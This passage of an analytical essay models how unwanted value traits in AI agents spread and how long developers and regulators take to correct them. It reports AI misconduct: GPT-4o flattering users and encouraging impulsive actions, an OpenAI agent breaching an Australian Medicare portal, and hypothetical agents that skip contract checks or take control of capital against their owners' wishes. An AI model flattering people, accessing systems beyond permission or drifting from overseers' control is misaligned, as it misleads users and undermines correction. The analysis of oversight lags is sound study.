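Developers can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world total for long once they hold most of it. Epoch AI illustrates this with two leading developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Half a year later it would reach 100%, which is impossible while anyone else has compute.

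The problem arises because the total includes the developers' own compute. If everyone else's compute triples each year, the developers' share reaches one half after 4.8 years and then grows more slowly, as the log-odds formula requires. In practice, either the developers' purchases would push the total up or their growth would fall. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require AI investment, which was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, to more than double annually. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

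The supply of new chips already grows more slowly than the installed total. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep that pace, growth in the total will eventually fall towards 2.5-fold a year.

### Why a boom is not a growth advantage

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. We can learn little about values from the size of this boom, because the same chips can run honest and dishonest agents. If the boom doubles both of the purchasing company's lines, their shares stay the same.

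Nor does all the money go back into growth. NVIDIA returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders that quarter, 43% of its net income.

The boom does show up as a growth advantage when spending is measured as a share of the whole economy. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from a stable average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. If the whole rise took place in the seven quarters after the end of 2024, the advantage over other spending was 0.38 a year. If that advantage held, half of American output would go into computers and the buildings around them within ten years. That would require an economy quite unlike today's, and even then it would be a shift in what people buy. It would become value displacement only if the systems running on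 those computers served people less well than what they replaced.

As with ChatGPT's traffic, we could tell whether the boom favours a trait only if we had figures broken down by how the models behave. Nobody publishes such figures for compute.

### Industry that builds itself

The ceiling on investment would rise if robots could build factories, power plants and more robots with little human labour. No such industry exists, so any doubling time for it is an assumption, though the reinvestment equation shows what that assumption involves.

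Suppose an industry's capital is worth three years of its output, it reinvests all of that output, and it loses 5% of its capital to depreciation each year. It then grows at a logarithmic rate of about 28% a year and doubles every two and a half years. If its owners paid half of the output to people instead, growth would fall to about 12% a year and the industry would double every six years. To double every year while reinvesting everything, it would need to operate with capital worth only 16 months of output. Robots that work around the clock might make this possible, but slow construction, scarce minerals or long waits for power connections could prevent it.

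If the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, robot-built industry that doubles every two and a half years would go from 1% to half of the total in about 19 years. If it doubled every year, it would take about seven. These times measure how fast robot-built industry could displace other industry, not whose values its managers would follow.

Selection between two robot industries could be slow even if both grow fast. Suppose one doubles every 12 months and the other, which takes more care of the people living nearby, doubles every 13. The careless industry's growth advantage is only 0.053 a year, so it would need 86 years to go from 1% of the capital to half. That would take 86 doublings, and it would run out of land and energy long before then. If the careful industry starts with most of the capital, growth may well end before it loses its majority. What happens afterwards depends on whether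 the careless industry can take land and energy from the careful one, which the reinvestment equation doesn't cover.

### Owning capital and directing it

All these growth rates concern who owns or pays for machines, but values take effect through whoever, or whatever, decides how to use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows how much ownership and use can differ. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google owned roughly a quarter of all AI compute sold, far more than OpenAI, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used about as much as OpenAI did, an estimated 1.6 million H100-equivalents, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

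A single contract can transfer control of computing capacity. In 2026, Anthropic rented a data centre with 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Anthropic used 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and xAI used 615,000, so Anthropic had 66% of the two companies' total. Moving 300,000 from xAI to Anthropic, with everything else unchanged, raises Anthropic's share to 83%, an increase of 0.89 in log odds. A fund with a 12% annual return would need about 50 years to gain as much on a fund with a 10% return.

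Anthropic could also load a different model onto those chips the following week. A data centre can replace every agent it runs in an afternoon, whereas a steel furnace uses the same process for decades. Peterka's model assumes that a losing technology shrinks no faster than its equipment wears out, but nothing makes this true of AI. So even though the reinvestment examples span centuries, human-favouring values may not last as long as human ownership does.

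AI systems can also gain control of capital without owning it. Suppose households own all the shares in a group of pension funds, and the funds let AI systems choose their investments. If the systems direct 5% of the money this year and 50% in two years, AI control has grown with an advantage of 1.5 a year, while the households still own all the shares. This is value displacement only if the systems stop investing as the households would want.

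People can still regain control of the capital they own. Households can dismiss a fund's manager, and a landlord can decline to renew a lease. A long contract delays this, and an owner who no longer understands what the agents are doing may not see a reason to act. Klein reports that the AI labs are becoming hyperscalers, companies that run enormous data centres. As the labs own more of their hardware, fewer outside landlords will be able to deny them the use of it.

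## How long correction and regulation take

Owners need time to take back control of their capital. The response lag, *L*, is the time from the first detectable sign of a problem to a change in growth rates. It has up to five steps: detecting the change, finding its cause, deciding on a remedy, putting the remedy into effect, and replacing the systems already in use.

Suppose the purchasing company's customers start complaining about hidden fees in March. An analyst spots the pattern in June and traces it to the second line of agents in July. In September the managers agree to change how the company copies its agents, and the new rule starts in November. The lag *L* is eight months, and for the first three nobody at the company knows there is a problem. If the company spends the winter retraining the agents it already has, that time doesn't count towards *L*, because the second line stopped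 gaining in November. It would count if the old agents kept multiplying until they were retrained.

### Withdrawing an update

The shortest well-documented lag is a few days. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday, after two days of watching user feedback and internal signals, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the standing instructions in the model's prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

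OpenAI could act in five days because it controlled every copy, still had the old version and needed nobody's permission. It also saved time by withdrawing the update before it fully understood the cause. OpenAI initially attributed the problem to several changes that had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery.

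Five days still underestimates *L*, because the first sign came before the launch. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. None of the pre-launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI has not disclosed how long before April 24 the testers raised their doubts.

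The fault was also unusually easy to see. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier.

A milder form of the same trait lasted much longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as a whole, not just the April update, as known for pleasing people. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. Some said they needed more time to move their work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a second removal, which it carried out on February 13, about six months after the first attempt and more than nine months after the rollback.

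Even then, the replacement was incomplete. GPT-4o stayed in the API, and some users were reportedly making their own substitutes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

These nine months don't measure a correction in the way the five days do, because OpenAI (2026) attributed the retirement to improvements in newer models and how few people still chose GPT-4o, not to flattery. (OpenAI's figure of 0.1% counts users, so the share of traffic used in the earlier estimate of 14 a year may have been somewhat different.) The episode shows that a developer with complete technical control may still wait for its customers to agree. Their feedback also shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so some of what users liked about the old model influenced its successors.

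### Telling the government

When a fault affects people outside the company, telling them can take longer than the technical repair. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The table uses Australian dates.

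| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By Aug 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| Sept 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| Sept 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| Sept 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| Sept 19 | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials | 92 |
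| Nov 10 | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator | 144 |

Detecting the breach took longer than any other step before the government knew about it. OpenAI had records of the breach from the first day but found it only when it reviewed old runs after another incident, at Hugging Face in July. It then waited four more weeks to tell the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation so it could give the Australian agencies a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

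The government had its own delays. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, and nearly 36 hours passed before anyone read it. The technical work then moved quickly. Services Australia was repairing and strengthening its systems on September 14, while most of the senior officials responsible for cyber security still hadn't heard of the breach.

New rules will take longer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and wants to penalise AI companies that fail to report cyber security incidents "rapidly". The legislation should follow in 2027. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that the duty to report would extend to "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with a developer's intentions.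 That could cover some early signs of value displacement, but only those the developer didn't intend. A purchasing company that was happy with agents that skip the checks would have nothing to report.

### Reporting deadlines and the time it takes to pass them

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, the trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026. These deadlines cover only the time between a developer's discovery of an incident and its report to the state.

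If a 72-hour reporting deadline had run from August 12, the Australian government would have learned of the Medicare breach by August 15 instead of September 10. With a 15-day deadline, it would have learned two weeks sooner than it did. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI itself didn't know about the breach.

Passing the laws took far longer than 15 days. A California senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect in January 2026, a year after its introduction. But the same senator had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. California therefore took 23 months from the first bill to a law in effect. New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. The governor signed it in December, and it takes effect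 on January 1, 2027, 22 months after its introduction.

The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026, when the governor signed it, that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. According to the firm, the audits start in 2028, about a year and a half after the signing. An auditor might find a slow change that no single incident would reveal, so for value displacement the audits could matter more than the reporting deadlines.

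A federal agency can write rules without waiting for a new law if an existing law gives it the power. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a lower figure from the advocacy group Public Citizen, about two and a half years for rules with large economic effects. At the Environmental Protection Agency, such rules took almost four years. The average exceeded four years when an agency first published an advance notice, which asks for views before the agency has a proposal.

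The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* disputes the idea that rulemaking is generally slow. In its data, the median time from the initial notice to the final rule was 401 days, and 46% of rules took less than a year.

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different starting points. Public Citizen counted from a rule's first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, which can be long before the agency publishes notice of a proposal. Cato counted from that notice and so left out much of the preparation. *L* begins earlier than either, at the first detectable sign, so the longer figures are probably closer to it. The time also varies widely by agency in Cato's data. The agency that runs the American Medicare programme needed just over a year for its median rule, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency's air office needed two and a half years for a significant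 one. A new AI regulator would have no such record from which to estimate how long its rules would take.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far and has one of the longest timelines. The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

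| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Apr 21, 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| Dec 6, 2022 | The Council, which represents the national governments, adopts its position | 20 |
| June 14, 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position | 26 |
| Dec 9, 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a political agreement | 32 |
| Mar 13, 2024 | Parliament approves the text | 35 |
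| May 21, 2024 | The Council approves it | 37 |
| Aug 1, 2024 | The law enters into force | 39 |
| Feb 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI apply | 45 |
| Aug 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| Aug 2, 2026 | Most other rules apply | 63 |
| Dec 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
| Aug 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside products apply | 87 |

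Even the 87 months leave out the preparation, which European Parliament's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) traces back to 2018.

The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later. Council and Parliament added one during the negotiations. Its duties have applied since August 2025. The first duties for high-risk systems, which were in the original proposal, are due to apply two years and four months after that.

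"High-risk" covers AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products. Under the original law, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started in August 2026 and those for products a year later. The main obstacle was a lack of technical standards, which spell out how a company can meet the law's requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a new one in August 2025, and published the first standard in October 2026.

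By then the EU had postponed the duties. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a larger package. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the package as a way to cut paperwork and allow more time for compliance. The Council gave its final approval on June 29, 2026, five weeks before the first of the duties would have applied. Postponing part of the law therefore took about seven months, compared with the 39 months the EU needed to bring it into force. The same package banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026, so the EU can also impose a narrow ban within about a year.

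If a law took as long as the AI Act to reach its first high-risk duties, there would be about 42 releases in that time at the recent Opus pace. That is nearly as many as the 46 releases it took for the unwanted trait in the earlier example to reach one half.

Even a law that is fully in force changes growth rates only if it affects what developers copy or what customers buy. A company can document its agents carefully, register them in the EU's database and keep copying whichever ones close the most orders.

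### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

International rules take even longer. In 2013, governments began discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human control, under a UN treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Thirteen years later, on November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing rules and gave themselves until 2028. It is not yet clear whether those rules will be binding.

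The delay came despite wide support. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while major arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country and six others had asked for formal negotiations, said "Diplomats are very slow," but diplomats from a hundred countries were apparently ready to move faster. The EU passed the AI Act in about three years partly because its governments could outvote a holdout.

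An agreement on AI values may take less time than the talks on autonomous weapons suggest, because a country that regulates shopping agents takes a smaller risk than an army that gives up an advantage to an enemy. But it could also be harder to reach, because there is no internationally accepted test for whether an agent puts its users' interests first, whereas negotiators can at least describe an autonomous weapon.

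### What the delays are for

Part of every lag is spent gathering evidence. When American agencies propose a rule, they normally have to publish it and invite comments. GAO says this is because public participation can improve rules, help ensure fair treatment and make agencies more accountable. An agency may skip the step for "good cause", for example in a natural disaster or a public health emergency. But agencies that did so often asked for comments afterwards, and GAO found that they frequently amended or finalised their rules in response. The comments evidently contained things the agencies hadn't known or considered, and without them the rules would have kept their mistakes.

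Such mistakes matter for AI because a hasty remedy can push a trait in the wrong direction. Suppose a regulator sees agents closing orders too quickly and requires them to ask the customer to confirm each order ten times. Customers would soon click through without reading, and agents that check contracts properly would no longer have time to. Like Lo and Zhao's misguided evaluator, a regulator that misdiagnoses the problem could reach the wrong target sooner by working faster.

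Getting consent also takes time. The EU's governments and its Parliament each spent more than a year and a half on their own positions before they could agree on a common text. OpenAI skipped this step when it first removed GPT-4o, and had to reverse its decision after hearing from people who depended on the model. Some of them wanted to keep a model that flattered them, so asking users doesn't automatically favour correction. But a remedy that ignores what people say they want is hard to reconcile with the aim of preserving human values.

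Rules can also be challenged in court. American judges can strike down a rule if the agency ignored important evidence or didn't explain its decision, so agencies spend time building a record that will survive a lawsuit. Court review protects existing rules as well as companies. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and in 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation because the agency hadn't given adequate reasons for it.

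Protections can disappear quickly when the procedure for removing them is short. In the United States, the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel recent federal rules by a simple majority. In *Rules Took Years to Craft…*, the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, counted 15 rules that Congress repealed this way in 2017, in an average of 48 days each. A government that could impose a safeguard on AI in seven weeks could probably remove one just as quickly, and companies that profit from an unwanted trait would lobby for the removal.

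Some delays protect nothing. Nobody gained from the day and a half that OpenAI's email sat unread, and probably nobody gained from the four weeks before OpenAI sent it. Institutions can also make some decisions in advance. For example, stock exchanges set the conditions for a trading halt before any crash, and health agencies agree on a routine for updating vaccines.

### Do institutions speed up with technology?

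Long lags would matter less if faster AI also made governments faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this won't happen by default. They expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. But people don't think, learn or talk any faster when technology improves, and many institutions follow fixed schedules, so both become slower relative to technology.

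MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks". In MacAskill and Moorhouse's other version, the century lasts its normal length but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

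MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the approval of the first American COVID vaccine as an example of fixed schedules. The Food and Drug Administration's advisers held their key meeting almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A legislature can shorten a notice period like this, but it is much harder to shorten the time people need to understand a problem and reach agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that very capable AI advisers might help significantly, but they think the speed of human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions.

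The tenfold acceleration is a forecast, and the accelerations measured so far are smaller. At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found for Anthropic's models, AI would progress as much during a four-year federal rulemaking as it used to in seven and a half years. Regulators would still fall further behind than before, but by much less than the forecast implies.

Institutions are also less rigid than the thought experiments suggest. Australia's government went from an unread email to a plan for a new regulator in two months. But both the Australian announcement and the EU's seven-month amendment came when politicians badly wanted a result, and neither government had to invent a way to measure the problem first.

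AI can probably speed up some steps of regulation more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator needs six months to detect a problem, four to find the cause, eight to decide, four to put the remedy into effect and two to replace old systems, for a total of 24 months. If AI makes detection and diagnosis ten times faster, those ten months shrink to one and the total falls to 15. But if selection also becomes ten times faster, a trait that would have lost its majority in 30 months loses it in three. The regulator would have finished six months before that happened, and now finishes a year after. The same pattern holds whenever steps that need people's agreement make up much of the total.

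### Why slow drift is harder to notice

The GPT-4o update and the Medicare breach are poor guides to how long it would take to detect a slow change in values. The update changed the model's behaviour for everyone within two days, and the breach was a single event in a log. The legal timelines are no better, because they start with a bill or a proposal, after somebody has already noticed a reason to act.

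A drifting trait is much harder to detect than a sudden change. If half of a company's agents suddenly went wrong, testing a dozen would be enough to detect it. In the earlier example, unwanted agents rise from 2% to 3% of a company's total in ten months. To have an 80% chance of confirming that rise at the usual 5% significance level, auditors would have to test about 3,800 randomly chosen agents at the start and another 3,800 at the end. To confirm it after one month, when the share has reached only 2.08%, they would have to test about 450,000 each time. Few companies run that many agents, so for most of them the practical way to detect a slow trend is to wait, which adds to *L*.

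Developers usually approve a new model by comparing it with the previous version, which can also miss a gradual drift. Suppose a developer blocks any version whose rate of flattering answers is at least two percentage points higher than the last version's. If each release raises the rate by one point, none is blocked. After 20 releases, or about three years at the Opus pace, the rate is 20 points higher than at the start, and most users may have come to regard this as normal.

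Comparing every version with the same fixed baseline would reveal that trend within a few releases. This needn't take much testing, since Ozer and colleagues compared 44 model versions on only 20 small tasks. But a fixed test only covers traits that somebody thought to include. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the update, but it added flattery to the tests a model must pass before launch only after the 2025 rollback.

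## What happens when the response comes late

While a company or a legislature works through the steps of a response, the unwanted trait keeps spreading. With a constant advantage *s*, its log odds rise by *s* each year, so over a lag of *L* years they rise by *s* × *L*. If p_d is the trait's share at the first detectable sign, its share p when the remedy takes effect follows from

logit(p) = logit(p_d) + sL

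Suppose the first sign of a trait appears when its share is 5%, and the response takes three years. By then the share reaches 6.6% if the trait's advantage, *s*, is 0.1 a year, and 51% if *s* is 1. For a given starting share, the result depends only on *s* multiplied by the delay, so a trait with an *s* of 1 would also stop at 6.6% if the response took just under four months.

The trait stays below half as long as

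sL < ln((1−p_d)/p_d)

The limit is ln 19, or 2.94, if the first sign comes when the trait is at 5%, and 4.6 if it comes at 1%. Catching the trait at 1% instead of 5% therefore gains about 20 months if *s* is 1, but only six weeks if *s* is 14.

### Which lags are short enough

The table shows the trait's share when the remedy takes effect, starting from 5%. The lags are the time OpenAI took to withdraw the flattering update, the average interval between recent Opus releases, the time California took to get from its first AI safety bill to a law in force, the average time a federal rule takes, and the wait for the EU AI Act's first high-risk duties.

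| Assumed *s* per year | Where the number comes from | 5 days | 57 days | 23 months | 4 years | 79 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | Illustration: funds earning 12% and 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 0.21 | Chip ownership, five largest owners | 5.0% | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11% | 17% |
| 0.35 | Illustration: the purchasing company | 5.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% | 18% | 35% |
| 0.64 | Illustration: 0.1 per release at the Opus pace | 5.0% | 5.5% | 15% | 41% | 78% |
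| 1 | Revenue, Anthropic against OpenAI | 5.1% | 5.8% | 26% | 74% | 97% |
| 14 | ChatGPT traffic, GPT-4o's successors | 6.0% | 32% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Every *s* here is an assumption about value traits. Three rows use illustrative numbers, and the other three use rates taken from things other than value traits.

In the top row, even the slowest law arrives well in time. In the bottom row, every law arrives after the trait has almost completely taken over, and only the developer can act soon enough. A fix in the next release would catch the trait at 32%, and one that took two releases would catch it at 81%. In the rows between, the outcome depends on which institution acts. At 0.64, a state law as quick as California's arrives with time to spare, an average federal rule arrives barely in time, and a law on the AI Act's timeline arrives too late. The real outcomes would be worse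 than the legal columns show, because those timelines start with a bill or a proposal rather than the first sign.

Laws also take effect gradually. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) divides the legal delay into a wait before the rollout and a rollout period in which coverage rises from 10% to 90%. If a rollout cancels a trait's advantage at a steady rate over D years, the trait gains about *s*·D/2 on top of *s*·L. The paper assumes AI infrastructure doubles every six months, a growth rate of 1.386 a year. A trait with that advantage would go from 5% to 43% in 23 months, and a one-year rollout would then take it to 60%.

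Slowing the trait's spread helps as much as speeding up the response, since halving *s* doubles the delay that people can tolerate. But a policy that slows one source of growth may leave others untouched. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long a follower in AI takes to catch up with the leader through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. Halving that spread extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. The model leaves out what such measures would cost and whether they are feasible.

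The most direct way to gain time is to stop copying. If the purchasing company freezes both lines while it investigates, their shares stay the same however long that takes. But the company loses some growth to competitors, which may be why companies would rather keep copying while they investigate.

### Undoing the change

A remedy that only cancels the trait's advantage leaves it with whatever share it has reached. To reverse the change, the remedy has to give the old type an advantage of its own. If that advantage is *r* a year, the share returns to its level at the first sign after

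sL/r years

Suppose the purchasing company sees the first sign when the second line has 15% of the agents, and changes its copying rule a year later, when the second line has 20%. If the new rule favours the first line by 0.35 a year, the second line's share falls back to 15% in another year. If the rule favours the first line by only 0.1 a year, this takes three and a half years.

The company can skip the wait by deleting agents. The odds have grown by a factor of e^(sL), so it has to delete a fraction 1 − e^(−sL) of the unwanted line, which is 30% in this case but would be 95% if sL were 3. Deleting 30% of a line is inconvenient, but deleting 95% of a line that has half the market would interrupt much of the work that customers depend on, so a late response is likely to be gradual too.

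### Correcting all the time

A company doesn't have to wait for one big remedy. It could audit its agents continuously and remove more of them whenever it finds more. Suppose the purchasing company tolerates a small share of careless agents and routinely removes just enough to keep it there. Let x be the gap between the actual and the tolerated share. When the share is too high, the careless agents multiply faster than the routine removes them, so the gap grows at a rate of about *s*. The company therefore removes extra agents in proportion to the gap, but its audit figures are *L* years old by the time it acts:

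x′(t) = s·x(t) − k·x(t−L)

Here x′ is the rate at which the gap changes and k is the strength of the correction. Even without a delay, k has to exceed *s*, or growth wins. To see roughly what the delay does, suppose the gap changes steadily. The old figure x(t−L) is then about x − L·x′, and the equation becomes

(1 − kL)·x′ = −(k − s)·x

The gap shrinks only if kL is below 1. Since k must be larger than *s*, *s*·L has to be below 1 too.

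Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, derive the exact limit. The longest delay that a correction of strength k can tolerate is

arccos(s/k) / √(k² − s²)

The longest workable delay is close to 1/*s* when k is barely above *s*, and it shrinks towards zero as k grows. So once *s*·L reaches 1, no correction of this kind works, however strong it is. An advantage of 0.35 a year allows a delay of almost three years, and 0.64 allows 19 months. An advantage of 14 allows only 26 days, so a company that corrects once per release, every 57 days, could not keep such a trait at a steady level this way.

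Correcting too strongly makes the careless line's share swing. With *s* at 0.35 and a one-year delay, the company has to remove at least 2.9% of the year-old gap every month. If it removes up to about 4%, the gap closes smoothly. Between 4% and 11%, the share overshoots a few times before it settles. Above 11%, the swings grow, with just under five years between peaks. The swings occur because the company's reports still show a gap for a year after it has closed, so the company keeps removing extra agents. The careless line then falls below the tolerated share and the company eases off, but a year later it is still easing off even though the line is growing again.

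#### Acting on a forecast

The company can avoid this limit by acting on a forecast instead of an old report. To make the forecast, it takes the latest audit, projects the growth over the coming *L* years, and subtracts the removals it has already ordered but not yet carried out. *Finite-dimensional predictor-based feedback stabilization of a 1D linear reaction-diffusion equation* (2015) proves that a correction based on such a forecast can stabilise the system it studies for any delay.

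But forecasts magnify errors. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, study a person who balances a stick on one hand and reacts after a delay of about 0.3 seconds. A short stick is harder to balance because it falls faster. They prove that, whatever strategy the person uses, some pattern of measurement errors grows by a factor of at least e^(pτ), where p is the rate at which the stick tips over and τ is the delay. This factor is about 2.6 for a stick with an effective length of one metre and about 6.5 for a quarter of a metre.

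For a value trait, the same bound is e^(sL). With a three-year lag, it is 1.4 if *s* is 0.1 and 20 if *s* is 1. The company also has to know *s*. If it assumes 0.8 when *s* is actually 1, its three-year forecast is too low by almost half. Without measured growth rates, forecasting can't yet make up for a long lag.

#### Slowing growth instead of removing agents

The limit also depends on how the company corrects. Suppose it removes nobody, but slows the copying of the careless line by an amount that rises with the line's last known odds, so that the line stops gaining at the tolerated level. If y is the odds divided by the tolerated odds, then

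y′(t) = s·y(t)·(1 − y(t−L))

This is Hutchinson's equation, which ecologists use for populations that respond late to crowding. Díaz, Hasík and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian*, review what mathematicians know about it. The odds settle at the tolerated level if *s*·L is at most π/2, or about 1.57. Above that, they can swing forever. (The mathematician E. M. Wright conjectured the first part in 1955, and the proof took more than 60 years and a great deal of computing.)

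These swings are limited because the odds can rise for only *L* more years after passing the tolerated level, at a rate of at most *s*, so they never exceed e^(*sL*) times that level. If the company tolerates a 5% share, the careless line's share stays below half as long as *sL* is below ln 19, the same condition as for a single late remedy.

Delayed systems don't always cycle, though. *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019) describes a related model with the delay in a different place. That model can't sustain oscillations, but a long delay drives the population extinct. So Hutchinson's equation alone isn't enough to predict regular cycles in AI values.

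#### When the correction hits its maximum

Real corrections have a maximum size, but the removal equation lets the correction be as large as the gap requires. The control engineer Stein (2003) explains that if a system is unstable, meaning that its deviations grow unless corrected, and the power to correct it is limited, a large enough disturbance will always send it out of control. Saab's Gripen fighter, which needed constant computer control to fly, crashed on landing during an early test flight in 1989. According to media reports that Stein cites, its hardware worked, but its control surfaces could not move as fast as the computer's commands required. In Stein's simulation of another unstable aircraft, the X-29, the plane handled small commands but went out of control when the command was slightly larger.

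A company's limit might be the number of agents it can retrain. If the purchasing company can retrain at most 5% of all its agents a year, the second line's share changes by

dp/dt = s·p(1−p) − 0.05

With *s* at 0.35, growth exceeds the retraining capacity once the share passes 17%, and the second line then gains ground even while the company retrains as many agents as it can. With a three-year lag, the company would have to see the first sign before the share reached 6.8%. If it could retrain 9% a year, growth would never exceed that capacity, because the second line never gains more than *s*/4, or 8.75%, in a year.

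Stein also gives a rule of thumb for aircraft: the controls should be reliable at speeds at least ten times the rate at which the plane becomes unstable. Applied very loosely to the purchasing company, this would mean a lag of three or four months. Nobody has tested such a rule on AI, but it shows that engineers want much more margin than the mathematical limit requires.

### When the power to respond shrinks

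In the retraining example, the company's capacity stays the same as the second line spreads, but it could also fall. If first-line agents review the contracts and report suspicious fees, the company gets fewer reports as those agents become rarer. If a regulator's budget or political support comes from people whose economic influence is shrinking, the regulator weakens too. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites Krook's prediction that human autonomy will decline slowly until it reaches a tipping point, beyond which people lose control of society to AI.

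The lag itself can grow. Suppose that a remedy takes a fixed amount of work and that only human-favouring carriers do it, so the work slows down as their share falls. With *s* at 1 and a first sign at 5%, a job that would take two years at full strength takes 2.4. A job of 2.5 years takes 3.4, and one of 2.9 years takes 5.2. A three-year job is never finished, because the workers disappear faster than the work gets done. In general, the work gets done only if

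sL₀ < ln(1/p_d)

where L₀ is the time it would take at full strength. For a first sign at 5%, the limit is 3.0, almost the same as the limit for staying below half.

A remedy can also start on time but have less effect. Suppose the unwanted type has an advantage of 0.35 a year, and a remedy reduces it by 0.5 a year when human-favouring carriers have a 100% share, and by proportionally less as their share falls. The table compares this remedy with one that always reduces the advantage by 0.5. In both cases, the first sign appears when the unwanted type's share is 5%, and the goal is to return it to that level.

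| Remedy starts after | Unwanted share by then | Recovery with constant power | Recovery with shrinking power |
|---|---|---|---|
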